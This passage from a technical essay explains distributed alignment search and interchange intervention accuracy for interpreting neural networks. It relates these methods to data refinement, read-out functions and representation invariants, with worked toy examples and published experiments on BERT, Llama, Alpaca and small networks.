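3. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer, and rotate both hidden states.
4. Replace the base's values in the reserved coordinates, the aligned subspace, with the source's values.
5. Rotate back, so that the vector again consists of neuron activations, and run the remaining layers.
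6. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's answer, and adjust the rotation slightly to bring them closer.

Steps 2 to 6 then repeat for many pairs of inputs. Training changes only the rotation and leaves the network's weights and the algorithm fixed.

#### The intervention as a formula

Write h_b and h_s for the base's and the source's hidden states, and R for the rotation matrix. Let D be the matrix that keeps the coordinates in the aligned subspace and sets all others to zero, and let I be the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. The new hidden state is

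$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,R\,h_b + D\,R\,h_s\big)$$

If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own set of coordinates, and the sets do not overlap. Each variable can take its value from a different source input.

DAS requires R to be *orthogonal*, meaning it can rotate or reflect the axes but must preserve all lengths and angles. Geiger and colleagues define the intervention for any invertible function, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines what happens when the map can be nonlinear.

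For a single variable, the formula has a simpler form. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the directions that span the aligned subspace, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Then

$$h^{*} = h_b + W W^{\mathsf{T}}(h_s - h_b)$$

The swap subtracts the base hidden state from the source hidden state, keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the aligned subspace, and adds that part to the base. In the toy example, W is the single direction (0.94, 0.34). The difference between source and base is also (0.94, 0.34), so the swap transfers all of it and produces (0.60, 1.28).

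This form also saves computation. For a hidden state of 512 numbers, the full rotation matrix has about 262,000 entries, while a two-dimensional aligned subspace needs only 1,024. Some researchers use only one dimension, as in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which looks for grammatical variables along single directions.

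#### The loss

Let a(b,s) be the algorithm's answer from step 2, and let p_R(a | b,s) be the probability that the network gives to answer a after the swap. DAS looks for the rotation that minimises the *cross-entropy loss*

$$\mathrm{Loss}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R\big(a(b,s) \mid b,s\big)$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss if the network assigns the algorithm's answer a probability of 1, and a lot if that probability is close to 0. *Gradient descent* repeatedly changes the entries of R a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

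The toy network shows why the method uses a loss rather than just counting right answers. With the base (0,1) and the source (1,1) again, undoing a rotation of 0, 10 or 20 degrees before swapping the first coordinate gives outputs of -0.26, -0.06 and 0.08. The answer is still wrong at 10 degrees, but a higher output means a higher probability of "true", so the loss is already lower than at 0 degrees, which shows which way to adjust the angle.

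However, one pair is not enough to find the rotation. At 30 degrees the output for this pair rises further, to 0.14, but the same angle fails on another pair, with base (1,1) and source (1,0). V1 is true in both, so the swap should leave the answer true. At 20 degrees the output stays at 0.08, but at 30 degrees it falls to -0.16 and the answer becomes false. The larger angle mixes some of the second input into the coordinate that should carry only the first.

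Gradient descent can also get stuck at a rotation that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Geiger and colleagues start from several random rotations and keep the best result. The researcher still has to choose the algorithm, the layer and the subspace size, and each combination needs its own training run.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

After training, researchers report how often the network and the algorithm agree. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is

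$$\mathrm{IIA}(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \big[\,\text{network's answer after the swap} = a(b,s)\,\big]$$

where N is the number of pairs and the square bracket counts as 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it does not. Geiger and colleagues define the average over all possible combinations of base and source. In practice researchers evaluate a finite set of pairs, and Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, put this directly into their definition.

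The toy network has four inputs, which makes 16 pairs of base and source. Swapping the first rotated coordinate gives the algorithm's answer for all 16, for an IIA of 100%. This works because the swap always produces the hidden state of a real input, the one with the source's first value and the base's second. Swapping the first neuron fails only for the pair in the table, so its IIA is 15 out of 16, or 94%.

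The algorithm's answer is false for 12 of the 16 pairs, so a network that answered false after every swap would already score 75%. An IIA means little without such a baseline, and this one would seem close to perfect even though the neuron mixes both inputs.

Intermediate scores are the hardest to interpret. Li and colleagues trained a small language model to compute a logical formula of the form "(A and B) or C". They used DAS to look for the formula's final value at a point in the network where the computation was still unfinished, and got an IIA of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs by which ones could exchange values successfully, the swaps worked well among inputs where "A and B" was false. The final value for these inputs is just C, so a subspace that tracked only C could produce the right results when values were swapped among them. It failed when the swap involved inputs where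 "A and B" was true. The score of 0.78 was an average over inputs where the hypothesis fit and inputs where it didn't.

IIA is also a share of sampled cases. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a standard statistical bound to show that about 18,400 randomly drawn tests are enough to estimate an accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, if the researcher fixes the number in advance. Even a perfect score on that many tests leaves room for rare failures, whereas Hoare's obligations, once proved, hold for every legitimate state.

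### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The network receives four objects, w, x, y and z. It has to output true if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones, and false otherwise. For example, the answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but false for (A, B, C, C).

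An obvious algorithm computes whether w = x, computes whether y = z, and checks whether the two truth values agree. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples, with each object represented by a random vector, until it answered every test question correctly, including questions about objects that were not in its training data. This accuracy does not show which algorithm the network uses, because it might instead carry the first object's identity forward and make all the comparisons at the end.

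Interchange interventions can tell these possibilities apart. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (C, D, E, E). The first pair is equal in the base but unequal in the source, so replacing the base's value for the variable w = x with the source's should change the answer from true to false. If the source is instead (C, C, D, E), its first pair is equal, like the base's, so the swap should have no effect.

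The table gives the IIA for different hypotheses and maps. In the rows for learned rotations, the network has 16 neurons per layer and each variable has eight coordinates.

| Map | Variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned rotation | both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| learned rotation | first equality relation only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| learned rotation | identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
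| best block of neurons from a brute-force search | both equality relations | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| neuron-aligned map nearest to the rotation | both equality relations | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

True and false answers are equally common, so chance is about 0.50. The hypothesis with both relations fits perfectly at layer 1, while the hypothesis about the first object's identity does no better than chance anywhere. By layer 3, no rotation isolates the relations, probably because the network has already combined them into its final answer. When the two pairs match, the objects may be equal in both pairs or unequal in both, so the answer alone does not determine either relation.

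The comparison with neurons is less conclusive than the gap between 1.00 and 0.60 suggests, because the brute-force search tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons. The neuron-aligned map nearest to the learned rotation scored 0.73, higher than any of those blocks. Trying every choice of 16 neurons from a layer of 32 would have meant testing about 600 million candidates, which Geiger and colleagues estimated would take about 19 years, compared with 502 seconds for DAS.

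The aligned subspaces can be small. With eight coordinates for each of two variables, the rotation used all 16 dimensions of the layer, but one coordinate per variable gave 0.88, and two gave 0.97.

A subspace that behaves like "w = x" might still contain the two objects, with a later layer comparing them. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by training another rotation inside the subspace for the first relation to find the identity of the first object. That rotation's IIA was about 0.51, so the subspace seems to hold the relation without the objects. In their word entailment experiment, the same check showed that the subspace did contain the individual words.

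Geiger and colleagues measured these IIAs on the pairs they used to train the rotations, and each is the best of three runs. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and evaluated the rotations on new pairs, where the average IIA was 0.997. They also measured the IIA separately on pairs where the swap changes the variable, because a map that did nothing would pass the test on pairs where source and base have the same value. The IIA on the pairs where the variable changes was 0.994.

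### Boundless DAS and the random-network control

The original method needs a separate run for every subspace size. For a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, that could mean 1,024 runs for one variable at one place. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removes this search with *Boundless DAS*, which learns the size along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate has a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the source's value is mixed in. The boundary between high and low weights can move, and it sharpens during training until each coordinate is either fully inside or fully outside the aligned subspace.

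Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted the model to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right.

All four algorithms that Wu and colleagues considered solve the task. The one that checks whether the price is above the lower limit and leaves the rest to the output step reached an IIA of 0.90. The one with separate variables for the lower and upper limits reached 0.86. The other two, which use the midpoint of the range or treat the range as a single variable, reached only 0.70 and 0.72. Where the search succeeded, each variable needed just 5 to 10% of the hidden state.

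Because the rotation has millions of adjustable numbers, the method might find a variable even where none exists, so Wu and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one at a place where the IIA had been 0.83, and it fell to 0.53. In the second, they trained Boundless DAS on a network with the same architecture but random weights, which cannot do the task. The IIAs ranged from 0 to 0.69, and always guessing the more common answer would have given 0.66.

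In the random network, the search found subspaces that made the network answer "yes" or "no", but without distinguishing between the two, and it could just as well make the network produce "dog" and "give". The IIA fell to 0 when Wu and colleagues changed the prompts or moved the map to another random network. In Alpaca, by contrast, a map learned for prices between $5.49 and $8.49 worked just as well for prices between $2.51 and $5.51, with an IIA of 0.95. That transfer is better evidence for the map than its score on prompts like those used to train it.

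### Months, weekdays and ordinary sums in Llama

Researchers have since used DAS to study many kinds of variable. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study the variables that determine which pronoun a model chooses. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find out how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

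Language models represent the months in a circle, with December next to January. Llama might find the month six months after August by moving six steps round this circle to February. Feucht and colleagues looked for three variables at the last token of the question: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. In one example, the base was "two months after April" and the source was "six months after October". Replacing the base's starting month with the source's should produce December, two months after October.

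Feucht and colleagues trained separate rotations after each half of every layer. A transformer layer first moves information between tokens and then processes each token separately, and the results changed sharply across the second half of layer 18. Just before it, swaps of the starting month and of the number to add worked in more than 95% of cases. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, while the IIA for the resulting month had reached 100%. The best aligned subspaces for months had only eight dimensions. Weekdays, hours and plain sums such as "6+8=" showed nearly the same pattern at the same layer, although the researchers had trained the rotations for these tasks separately.

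This suggested that Llama might use ordinary addition for all of these tasks. To test this, they swapped hidden states between tasks, using the aligned subspaces for both. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Moving the result of "six months after August" into a sum made it answer 14. August is the eighth month, so Llama apparently adds 8 and 6, then converts 14 to February.

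Scores on month questions alone could not have shown whether the subspace holds a number or a month, because a subspace that holds 14 and one that holds "February" lead to the same answer when the source and the base are both questions about months. The difference appeared only when Feucht and colleagues moved the contents into an addition problem. Contents taken from questions whose answer was March then produced 3 or 15, depending on the numbers involved. Even when Llama got a question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. The error often came in converting the sum to a month.

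Other variables have been harder to find. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026), Dalton used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in written addition, the 1 that moves to the next column when the digits in a column add up to ten or more. The model was Olmo-3-7B, whose developers have published several stages of its training. Dalton chose pairs of sums where swapping the carry into one column should change exactly one digit of the answer. On 64 new pairs, the model gave the complete predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) at an early stage of fine-tuning and for eight pairs (12.5%) in its final version.

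Olmo may still have a variable for the carry. Simple classifiers could predict the carry from the hidden state, so the information was there in some form. Dalton lists several possible reasons for the failure, including that the carry has a non-linear representation, the training got stuck, the swaps were in the wrong place, or Olmo does not add in the way the hypothesis assumes. Wu and colleagues had similarly warned that Boundless DAS can miss variables with a strongly non-linear representation and can test only the algorithms that someone thinks of.

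### Choosing where to look with optimal transport

Choosing a location takes a lot of compute in large models because DAS must train a new rotation for every layer and token position under consideration. PLOT, a method by Chang and colleagues, narrows down the locations before training any rotations.

Chang and colleagues compare the effects of swaps to find which sites in the network may correspond to which variables. For a set of paired base and source inputs, they record how swapping each variable changes the algorithm's output. They also record how swapping each candidate site, which may be a neuron, a block of neurons or a whole layer, changes the network's output. Suppose that swapping a carry changes the third digit of the answer for some pairs but not for others. A site whose swap changes the same digit for the same pairs is a good candidate for that carry.

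The method then matches all the variables with all the sites at once by *optimal transport*, a mathematical technique for moving quantities from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here each variable has a fixed amount of weight to distribute, and sending weight to a site costs more the less their effects resemble each other. A variable may divide its weight among several sites. If u_i is the record of effects for variable i, v_j the record for site j, and Π_ij the weight that goes from one to the other, the total cost is

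$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,\lVert u_i - v_j\rVert^2$$

Chang and colleagues add a term that makes the problem faster to solve, and for large networks they allow irrelevant sites to receive no weight. They can then swap the highest-weighted sites directly, repeat the matching on smaller parts of a promising site, or train DAS only on that site.

They tried the last option on two tasks. In the first, a small recurrent network added two four-digit binary numbers column by column, so each carry could be in any of four successive hidden states. In the second, Google's language model Gemma-2-2B answered multiple-choice questions. The variables were the position of the right answer and the letter next to it, and each could be in any of the model's 26 layers.

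| Task | Method | Average IIA | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| binary addition | DAS at every site | 0.991 | 54.7 seconds |
| binary addition | DAS at sites chosen by PLOT | 0.991 | 15.2 seconds |
| multiple choice | DAS at every site | 0.896 | 509.6 minutes |
| multiple choice | DAS at sites chosen by PLOT | 0.875 | 25.3 minutes |

The runtime fell by a factor of about 3.6 for addition and 20 for the multiple-choice questions. Addition lost no accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions in Gemma, the IIA for the position of the right answer fell from 0.922 to 0.881, while the IIA for the letter hardly changed.

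PLOT can also run without rotations, which tests individual neurons more fairly than the original brute-force search did. On hierarchical equality, Chang and colleagues used it to select neurons from across all three layers and adjust how strongly to change each one. The average IIA was 0.993, almost the same as the 0.997 for DAS, and the whole procedure took about 4 seconds instead of 184. A learned rotation was therefore not essential for that task. It mattered much more for binary addition, where swapping blocks of neurons reached an IIA of at most 0.79, compared with 0.991 for the learned rotations.

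## Finding where a variable is stored and reading its value

DAS produces a rotation and a set of reserved coordinates. An abstraction function returns an abstract value, such as a set or a truth value, and discards everything else about the state. The rotation returns another vector of the same length, and rotating back recovers the original, so the rotation is not the network's abstraction function.

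The toy network for "and" shows what is missing. The table shows how each of the network's four possible hidden states maps to a value of V1, the algorithm's copy of the first input.

| Input | Hidden state | After rotation | Aligned coordinate | V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | false |
| (0,1) | (-0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) | 0 | false |
| (1,0) | (0.94, 0.34) | (1, 0) | 1 | true |
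| (1,1) | (0.60, 1.28) | (1, 1) | 1 | true |

The rotation maps four different vectors to four different vectors, so it keeps the inputs (1,0) and (1,1) distinct. Dropping the second coordinate then makes them indistinguishable, which is right because V1 is true for both. The result is still the number 1, and a function called the *read-out* maps it to true.

The counterpart of an abstraction function is therefore a composition of three steps. With R for the rotation, D for the matrix that keeps only the aligned subspace, and τ for the read-out, the abstraction function for one variable is

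$$A(h) = \tau(D\,R\,h)$$

If the algorithm has several variables, each has its own D and τ, and their values together make up the abstract state. The steps correspond to parts of the abstraction function for red-black trees:

| Step | Neural network | Red-black tree |
|---|---|---|
| find the relevant information | rotate the hidden state | go to the element in each node |
| ignore the rest | drop the coordinates outside the aligned subspace | ignore the colours |
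| turn what remains into an abstract value | apply the read-out | collect the elements into a set |

A programmer does not have to search for the elements, because the code declares where each node stores its element. The programmer does have to state what the elements represent. DAS searches for where a variable is stored but does not specify how to read its value from that location.

### Why DAS can do without a read-out

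The theory behind DAS does include read-outs. Geiger and colleagues define an alignment as assigning each variable X of the algorithm a set of variables in the network and a function τ_X from their values to the value of X. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes the same structure for distributed representations, with an invertible map, a division of the resulting coordinates into groups, and a read-out for each group. It adds that DAS "mostly ignores" how these read-outs work, because training uses only the read-out for the final output.

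Chang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their work on PLOT. They call the result of such a search an *intervention handle*, which identifies what parts of the network to modify and how. They write that a handle "specifies an intervention rather than a map" from neural values to abstract ones. In their view, a high IIA supports the proposed correspondence on the tested pairs but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

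Training works without a read-out because a swap only copies numbers, without anyone needing to know which value they stand for, and DAS compares the network with the algorithm only by their final answers.

As a result, two algorithms that assign different values to the stored variable can get identical scores. Suppose another algorithm has a variable W1 that is true when the first input is *false*, and outputs true when W1 is false and V2 is true. Take the base (false, true) and the source (true, true). Swapping V1 changes it from false to true, swapping W1 changes it from true to false, and either swap changes the answer to true. The two algorithms predict the same answer for all 16 pairs because both combine the source's first input with the base's second. The same rotation therefore gives both an IIA of 100%. They differ only in the read-out, where a coordinate of 1 means true for V1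 and false for W1.

An IIA of 100% over all possible pairs of base and source guarantees that some read-out exists, provided that any two values of the variable lead to different answers for at least one base. Suppose two sources produce the same coordinates in the aligned subspace. Copying from either source gives the network the same hidden state, so its answers agree for every base. Because the IIA is 100%, the algorithm's answers agree too, and the variable must have the same value for both sources. Each set of coordinates that some input produces therefore has exactly one value. Subrahmanyam obtained abstraction functions for data types in a similar way, by treating states as equal when no observer can tell them apart.

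This guarantee is weak in practice. Two different inputs to a real network hardly ever produce exactly the same coordinates, so a long enough lookup table could assign the right value to each. How much of the computation the read-out has to do is more important.

### A subspace that passed for word entailment

Geiger and colleagues ran into this problem with BERT, an early language model from Google, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because a taxi is a car. A negation reverses the relation, since people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The hypothesised algorithm determines whether the first word entails the second, then reverses the result if there is a negation.

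BERT solved this task perfectly. It has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers to represent each token. Geiger and colleagues searched the vector of one special token, which the model uses to make its final prediction. At layer 9, the IIA for word entailment was 1.00 for all three subspace sizes they tried. It looked as though BERT had a variable for "this word entails that word".

Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the subspace to look for the identity of a single word in half of its coordinates. If the base input contains "car" and "vehicle", the answer is "entails". If half of the subspace holds the second word, replacing that word with "taxi" there should change the answer to "neutral", because not every car is a taxi. These swaps gave the predicted answer in 97 to 98% of cases, whereas the same check in the hierarchical equality network had done no better than chance.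 They concluded that the apparent entailment variable was a "data structure" containing the identities of both words, although they had tested for only one word.

The design of this test leaves some doubt. To avoid pairs with no clear relation, such as "car" and "tree", the test used replacement words that were more general or more specific than the word in the first sentence, and put each new pair into new sentences. If those sentences served as the source inputs, as the description suggests, then the source for the example above contained "car" and "taxi". That source already had the relation that the swap was supposed to produce, so half a subspace would have passed even if it held only the relation. Sources with the opposite relation would distinguish the two explanations.

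If the subspace holds the two words, as Geiger and colleagues suggest, an abstraction function for entailment still exists. It rotates the hidden state, keeps the subspace, and looks up whether the first word entails the second. But the lookup then computes entailment, and BERT's later layers still have to compute it too, so it would be wrong to conclude that BERT has done so by layer 9. If the subspace holds the relation itself, the read-out could be as simple as checking whether a number is above a threshold. The IIA of 1.00 is compatible with both possibilities.

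Programmers do not have this problem. An abstraction function can involve any amount of calculation, because it appears only in the proof and the program never runs it. For example, the pair (2,4) can represent one half even if the program never divides 2 by 4.

### Maps in both directions

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) requires researchers to state their read-outs explicitly, together with maps in the opposite direction. It takes both from *abstract interpretation*, a technique Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s for analysing programs by approximating what they do. Such an analysis might track only whether each number is positive, negative or zero. Its abstraction function maps 7 to "positive", and its *concretisation function* maps "positive" to the set of all positive numbers.

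A network needs a single vector to continue its computation, so Palumbo and colleagues use concretisation functions that return one vector for each abstract value. In the toy network, (true, false) would become (0.94, 0.34). In larger networks, many hidden states share an abstract value, so the researcher has to choose one vector to represent them, such as their average. The downwards simulations of He and colleagues also lead from abstract values to concrete states, but they are used only in proofs, whereas Palumbo and colleagues feed the vector to the rest of the network and observe the result.

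Language models can map hidden states to text and back. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so showing that the network uses what a description mentions requires a separate test. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

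### Four axioms

Palumbo and colleagues divide the network into a sequence of components, such as layers, and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps. Let T_i(x) be the network's state after its first i components on input x, and let S_i stand for the remaining components, so that the network's answer is t(x) = S_i(T_i(x)). Let h_i be step i of the algorithm, and H_i its first i steps together. The abstraction and concretisation functions after component i are α_i and γ_i, and α₀ translates the input. For a random input, each of these equations must hold with a probability of at least 1 - ε:

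$$\begin{aligned}
\text{prefix equivalence:}\quad & \alpha_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(\alpha_0(x)) \\
\text{component equivalence:}\quad & \alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x))) \\
\text{prefix replaceability:}\quad & t(x) = S_i(\gamma_i(H_i(\alpha_0(x)))) \\
\text{component replaceability:}\quad & t(x) = S_i(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))))
\end{aligned}$$

In words:

- *Prefix equivalence* means that running the algorithm from the start gives the same value as reading it out of the network at the corresponding point.
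- *Component equivalence* makes this comparison for a single step, which starts from the value read out of the network just before it.
- *Prefix replaceability* means that one can run the first i steps of the algorithm, turn the result into a vector and let the network finish, without changing its answer.
- *Component replaceability* requires the same when the algorithm replaces only one component.

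Component equivalence is the commuting diagram from data refinement, with a small probability of failure allowed. Prefix equivalence is what Hoare proves from that diagram by induction, but here the errors can add up at each step. If each component fails on 1% of inputs, the prefix may fail on up to 10% after ten components, and after a hundred there is no guarantee. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues could derive even this weak bound only by assuming that every component is invertible and that each γ_i is the exact inverse of α_i. Researchers therefore have to test the prefixes as well as the individual components.

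### Error rates for a logic network

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a logical formula with up to five variables and ten clauses, such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂". The network has to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. It got 99.76% of the test formulas right.

The network has two blocks. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the first collects the clauses. In the second, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and the network outputs yes if any of these neurons is active enough. It solves the problem by trying assignments, which is feasible because five variables allow only 32 of them.

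The read-out for a clause is whichever possible clause has the standard vector most similar in direction to the network's vector. The concretisation function puts these standard vectors back into the network. Each of the 34 neurons is read as true if its activation is above 0.5. The error rates in the table are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals.

| Axiom | Clauses | 34 neurons | Final answer |
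|---|---|---|---|
| prefix equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
| component equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.00433 |
| prefix replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| component replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.00433 |

The smallest figure corresponds to no errors on the test set if "a or b" and "b or a" count as the same clause. If order matters, the error rate for reading out the clauses is 0.849. The right abstract value is therefore an unordered pair, which makes sense because order does not affect whether a clause is true.

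Read-outs are worth checking separately because a test based only on final answers can favour a description that fits the neurons less well. The figures in the table come from describing each neuron with a decision tree, which can express rules such as "satisfied by this assignment but not by that one". Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler description, in which a neuron is active whenever at least one assignment on a list satisfies the formula. Its error rate in predicting the neurons' states was 0.309, compared with 0.182 for the decision trees. Yet when they used the simpler description to replace the network up to that point, the final answer changed for only 0.29% of formulas, compared with 1.28% for the decision trees.

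Final answers also depend on the concretisation function. Palumbo and colleagues set each active neuron to 2, well above the read-out's threshold of 0.5. Without this amplification, the replacement changed 24.9% of the answers with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simpler description. A poor choice of vector can therefore cause a high error rate for replaceability even when the algorithm is right.

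To show that prefixes need their own test, the researchers changed the algorithm's first step so that it replaced 1% of clauses with random ones. Component equivalence for the final answer still had an error rate of 0.00433, because this test starts from values in the unaltered network. The error rate for prefix equivalence rose from 0.0128 to 0.0315.

### Modular addition and the meaning of "equal"

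The other network, from earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, adds two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They had concluded that it represents the numbers a and b by the sines and cosines of angles such as w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113 for five values of k. It then uses identities such as

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

to get the sines and cosines for the sum. Finally, it chooses the answer c for which the five values of cos(w_k(a + b - c)) have the largest total. They all reach their maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113.

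Palumbo and colleagues learned linear abstraction and concretisation functions for this network and found an error rate of 0.000335, which again means no failures on the test set. But this figure depends on how equality is defined. Sines and cosines are real numbers, and a read-out almost never returns exactly the predicted values. Palumbo and colleagues therefore treated two values for the sines and cosines of the sum as equal if they had the same effect on the later steps of both the network and the algorithm. When they instead rounded to one decimal place, the error rate for both equivalence axioms was 1.

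Subrahmanyam treats data structures in a similar way. For a network, however, this notion of equality removes much of what the equivalence axioms were supposed to add. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores irrelevant variation but checks the internal values less strictly. The perfect result shows that the read-out values lead to the right answers, but the failure after rounding shows that they are not exactly the sines and cosines in the hypothesis.

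### What interchange interventions can and cannot tell apart

Palumbo and colleagues object that IIA never directly checks whether the network's internal values match the algorithm's. In an example they take from Scheurer and colleagues, a network stores 1/x for a positive input x, while the algorithm stores x itself. If x is 4 in the source, a swap puts 1/4 into the network and 4 into the algorithm, and both then produce the answer for 4. The outputs match after every swap, so the IIA is perfect even though the stored numbers differ.

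Their axioms distinguish these cases only if one restricts the maps. All four axioms hold when the abstraction function is α(y) = 1/y and the concretisation function also takes the reciprocal. A linear read-out cannot compute the reciprocal, because one that correctly maps 1 to 1 and 1/2 to 2 maps 1/4 to 2.5 instead of 4. Requiring an explicit read-out therefore helps mainly by showing how much calculation the researcher has put into it.

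Defenders of causal abstraction can point out that its definition already includes τ, which Palumbo and colleagues themselves identify with their α. The objection is to IIA as a score. Researchers could fit a read-out to an aligned subspace and test it on new inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues also object that causal abstraction has no concretisation function. Because the abstraction function is many-to-one, its inverse returns a set of hidden states rather than a single one. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying a vector, with all its other details, from a real input that has the desired value. Standard vectors lose some of these details, and inserting them in the 2-SAT network changed up to 4.2% of the answers, even though the clause read-out made no errors. Palumbo and colleagues attribute these changes to the influence of earlier clauses, which the standard vectors leave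 out, and to using an average vector for the token where the network gives its answer.

Sometimes a network's output can reveal the stored value, much as an observer reveals something about an abstract value. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of a question about months into an addition problem, Llama answered 14 instead of February. In the word entailment experiment, BERT could answer only "entails" or "neutral", so no single swap could make it name the word in the subspace. Researchers would have to infer the word from BERT's answers for many partner words, just as a client could reconstruct a set from membership tests.

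## Which states each map has to cover

The abstraction function for search trees maps even an out-of-order tree to a set, but lookups in that tree can give wrong answers. The representation invariant specifies which trees can be searched reliably. A read-out from a network also works only for certain hidden states, but nobody has specified which ones.

### A coordinate that is neither true nor false

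Even the toy network for "and" has such a limit. In terms of the rotated coordinates, its output is approximately

$$1.28\,y_1 + 0.60\,y_2 - 1.8$$

The network's inputs are always 0 or 1, so y₁ and y₂ are too, and reading 1 as true and 0 as false is exactly right. The table shows what happens if someone sets y₁ to other values.

| y₁ | Output when y₂ = 0 | Output when y₂ = 1 | y₁ acts as |
|---|---|---|---|
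| 0 | -1.80 (false) | -1.20 (false) | false |
| 0.5 | -1.16 (false) | -0.56 (false) | false |
| 1 | -0.52 (false) | 0.08 (true) | true |
| 1.5 | 0.12 (true) | 0.72 (true) | neither |

At 1.5, the network outputs true even when y₂ is 0. Neither true nor false works as the value of V1 there, because "true and false" and "false and false" are both false. The read-out therefore has to be undefined at 1.5.

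The toy network thus has an unstated invariant that both coordinates are 0 or 1. The invariant could be wider. As long as y₂ is 0 or 1, y₁ acts as false up to about 0.94 and as true from there to about 1.40. But the limits for each coordinate depend on the value of the other. When the other coordinate is 1, y₁ = 0.95 and y₂ = 0.88 each act as true, but together they give an output of -0.06, which is false. A wider invariant would have to constrain both coordinates jointly, much as the order invariant compares elements in different parts of a tree.

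### The states that real inputs produce

MIT's *Reading 7* (2024) describes a representation invariant as the set of concrete states on which the abstraction function is defined. For a trained network, the closest counterpart is the set of hidden states that real inputs produce, called *natural* states.

Programmers usually choose an invariant that covers more states than their code ever produces. For example, every AVL operation leaves the tree balanced, but the proof that lookups are correct also covers unbalanced trees. Researchers who study a neural network, by contrast, have only a sample of its natural states and no proof that covers other states.

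Taken literally, a natural state is one that some prompt produces. Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) conclude in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that the natural states are only a countable set of points in a continuous space. Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to a hidden state. The paper's proof shows that, for a typical steering vector, almost surely no prompt produces the resulting state. In practice, researchers therefore ask whether a state is close to natural ones.

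Interchange interventions make this question pressing because they write directly into the hidden state. MIT's first version of the tweet class has public fields, so a client can overwrite the author's name without going through the class's operations. An experimenter who replaces part of a hidden state between two layers has the same kind of access, and the next layer processes whatever vector it receives.

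### Strict and input-restricted abstraction

How much this matters depends on the definition of causal abstraction. In the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues give a strict definition, which requires the network and the algorithm to agree for every input and every intervention on the network. They write that the toy network meets this definition after the rotation because its IIA is 100%. But setting y₁ to 1.5 is also an intervention, and no read-out makes the network and the algorithm agree at that value. Their conclusion holds only if such values are excluded.

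In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues allow this exception by letting a read-out be undefined for some values and matching an intervention on the network with one on the algorithm only where the two correspond. Setting y₁ to 1.5 then has no counterpart, so the condition does not apply to it. If an intervention has a counterpart but the run ends in a state where the map is undefined, they count that as a failure. This is close to Hoare's requirement that an operation starting in a legitimate state also end in one.

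Data refinement theory therefore allows for an invariant, the set of states where the abstraction function is defined. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which has no read-out, does not specify such a set.

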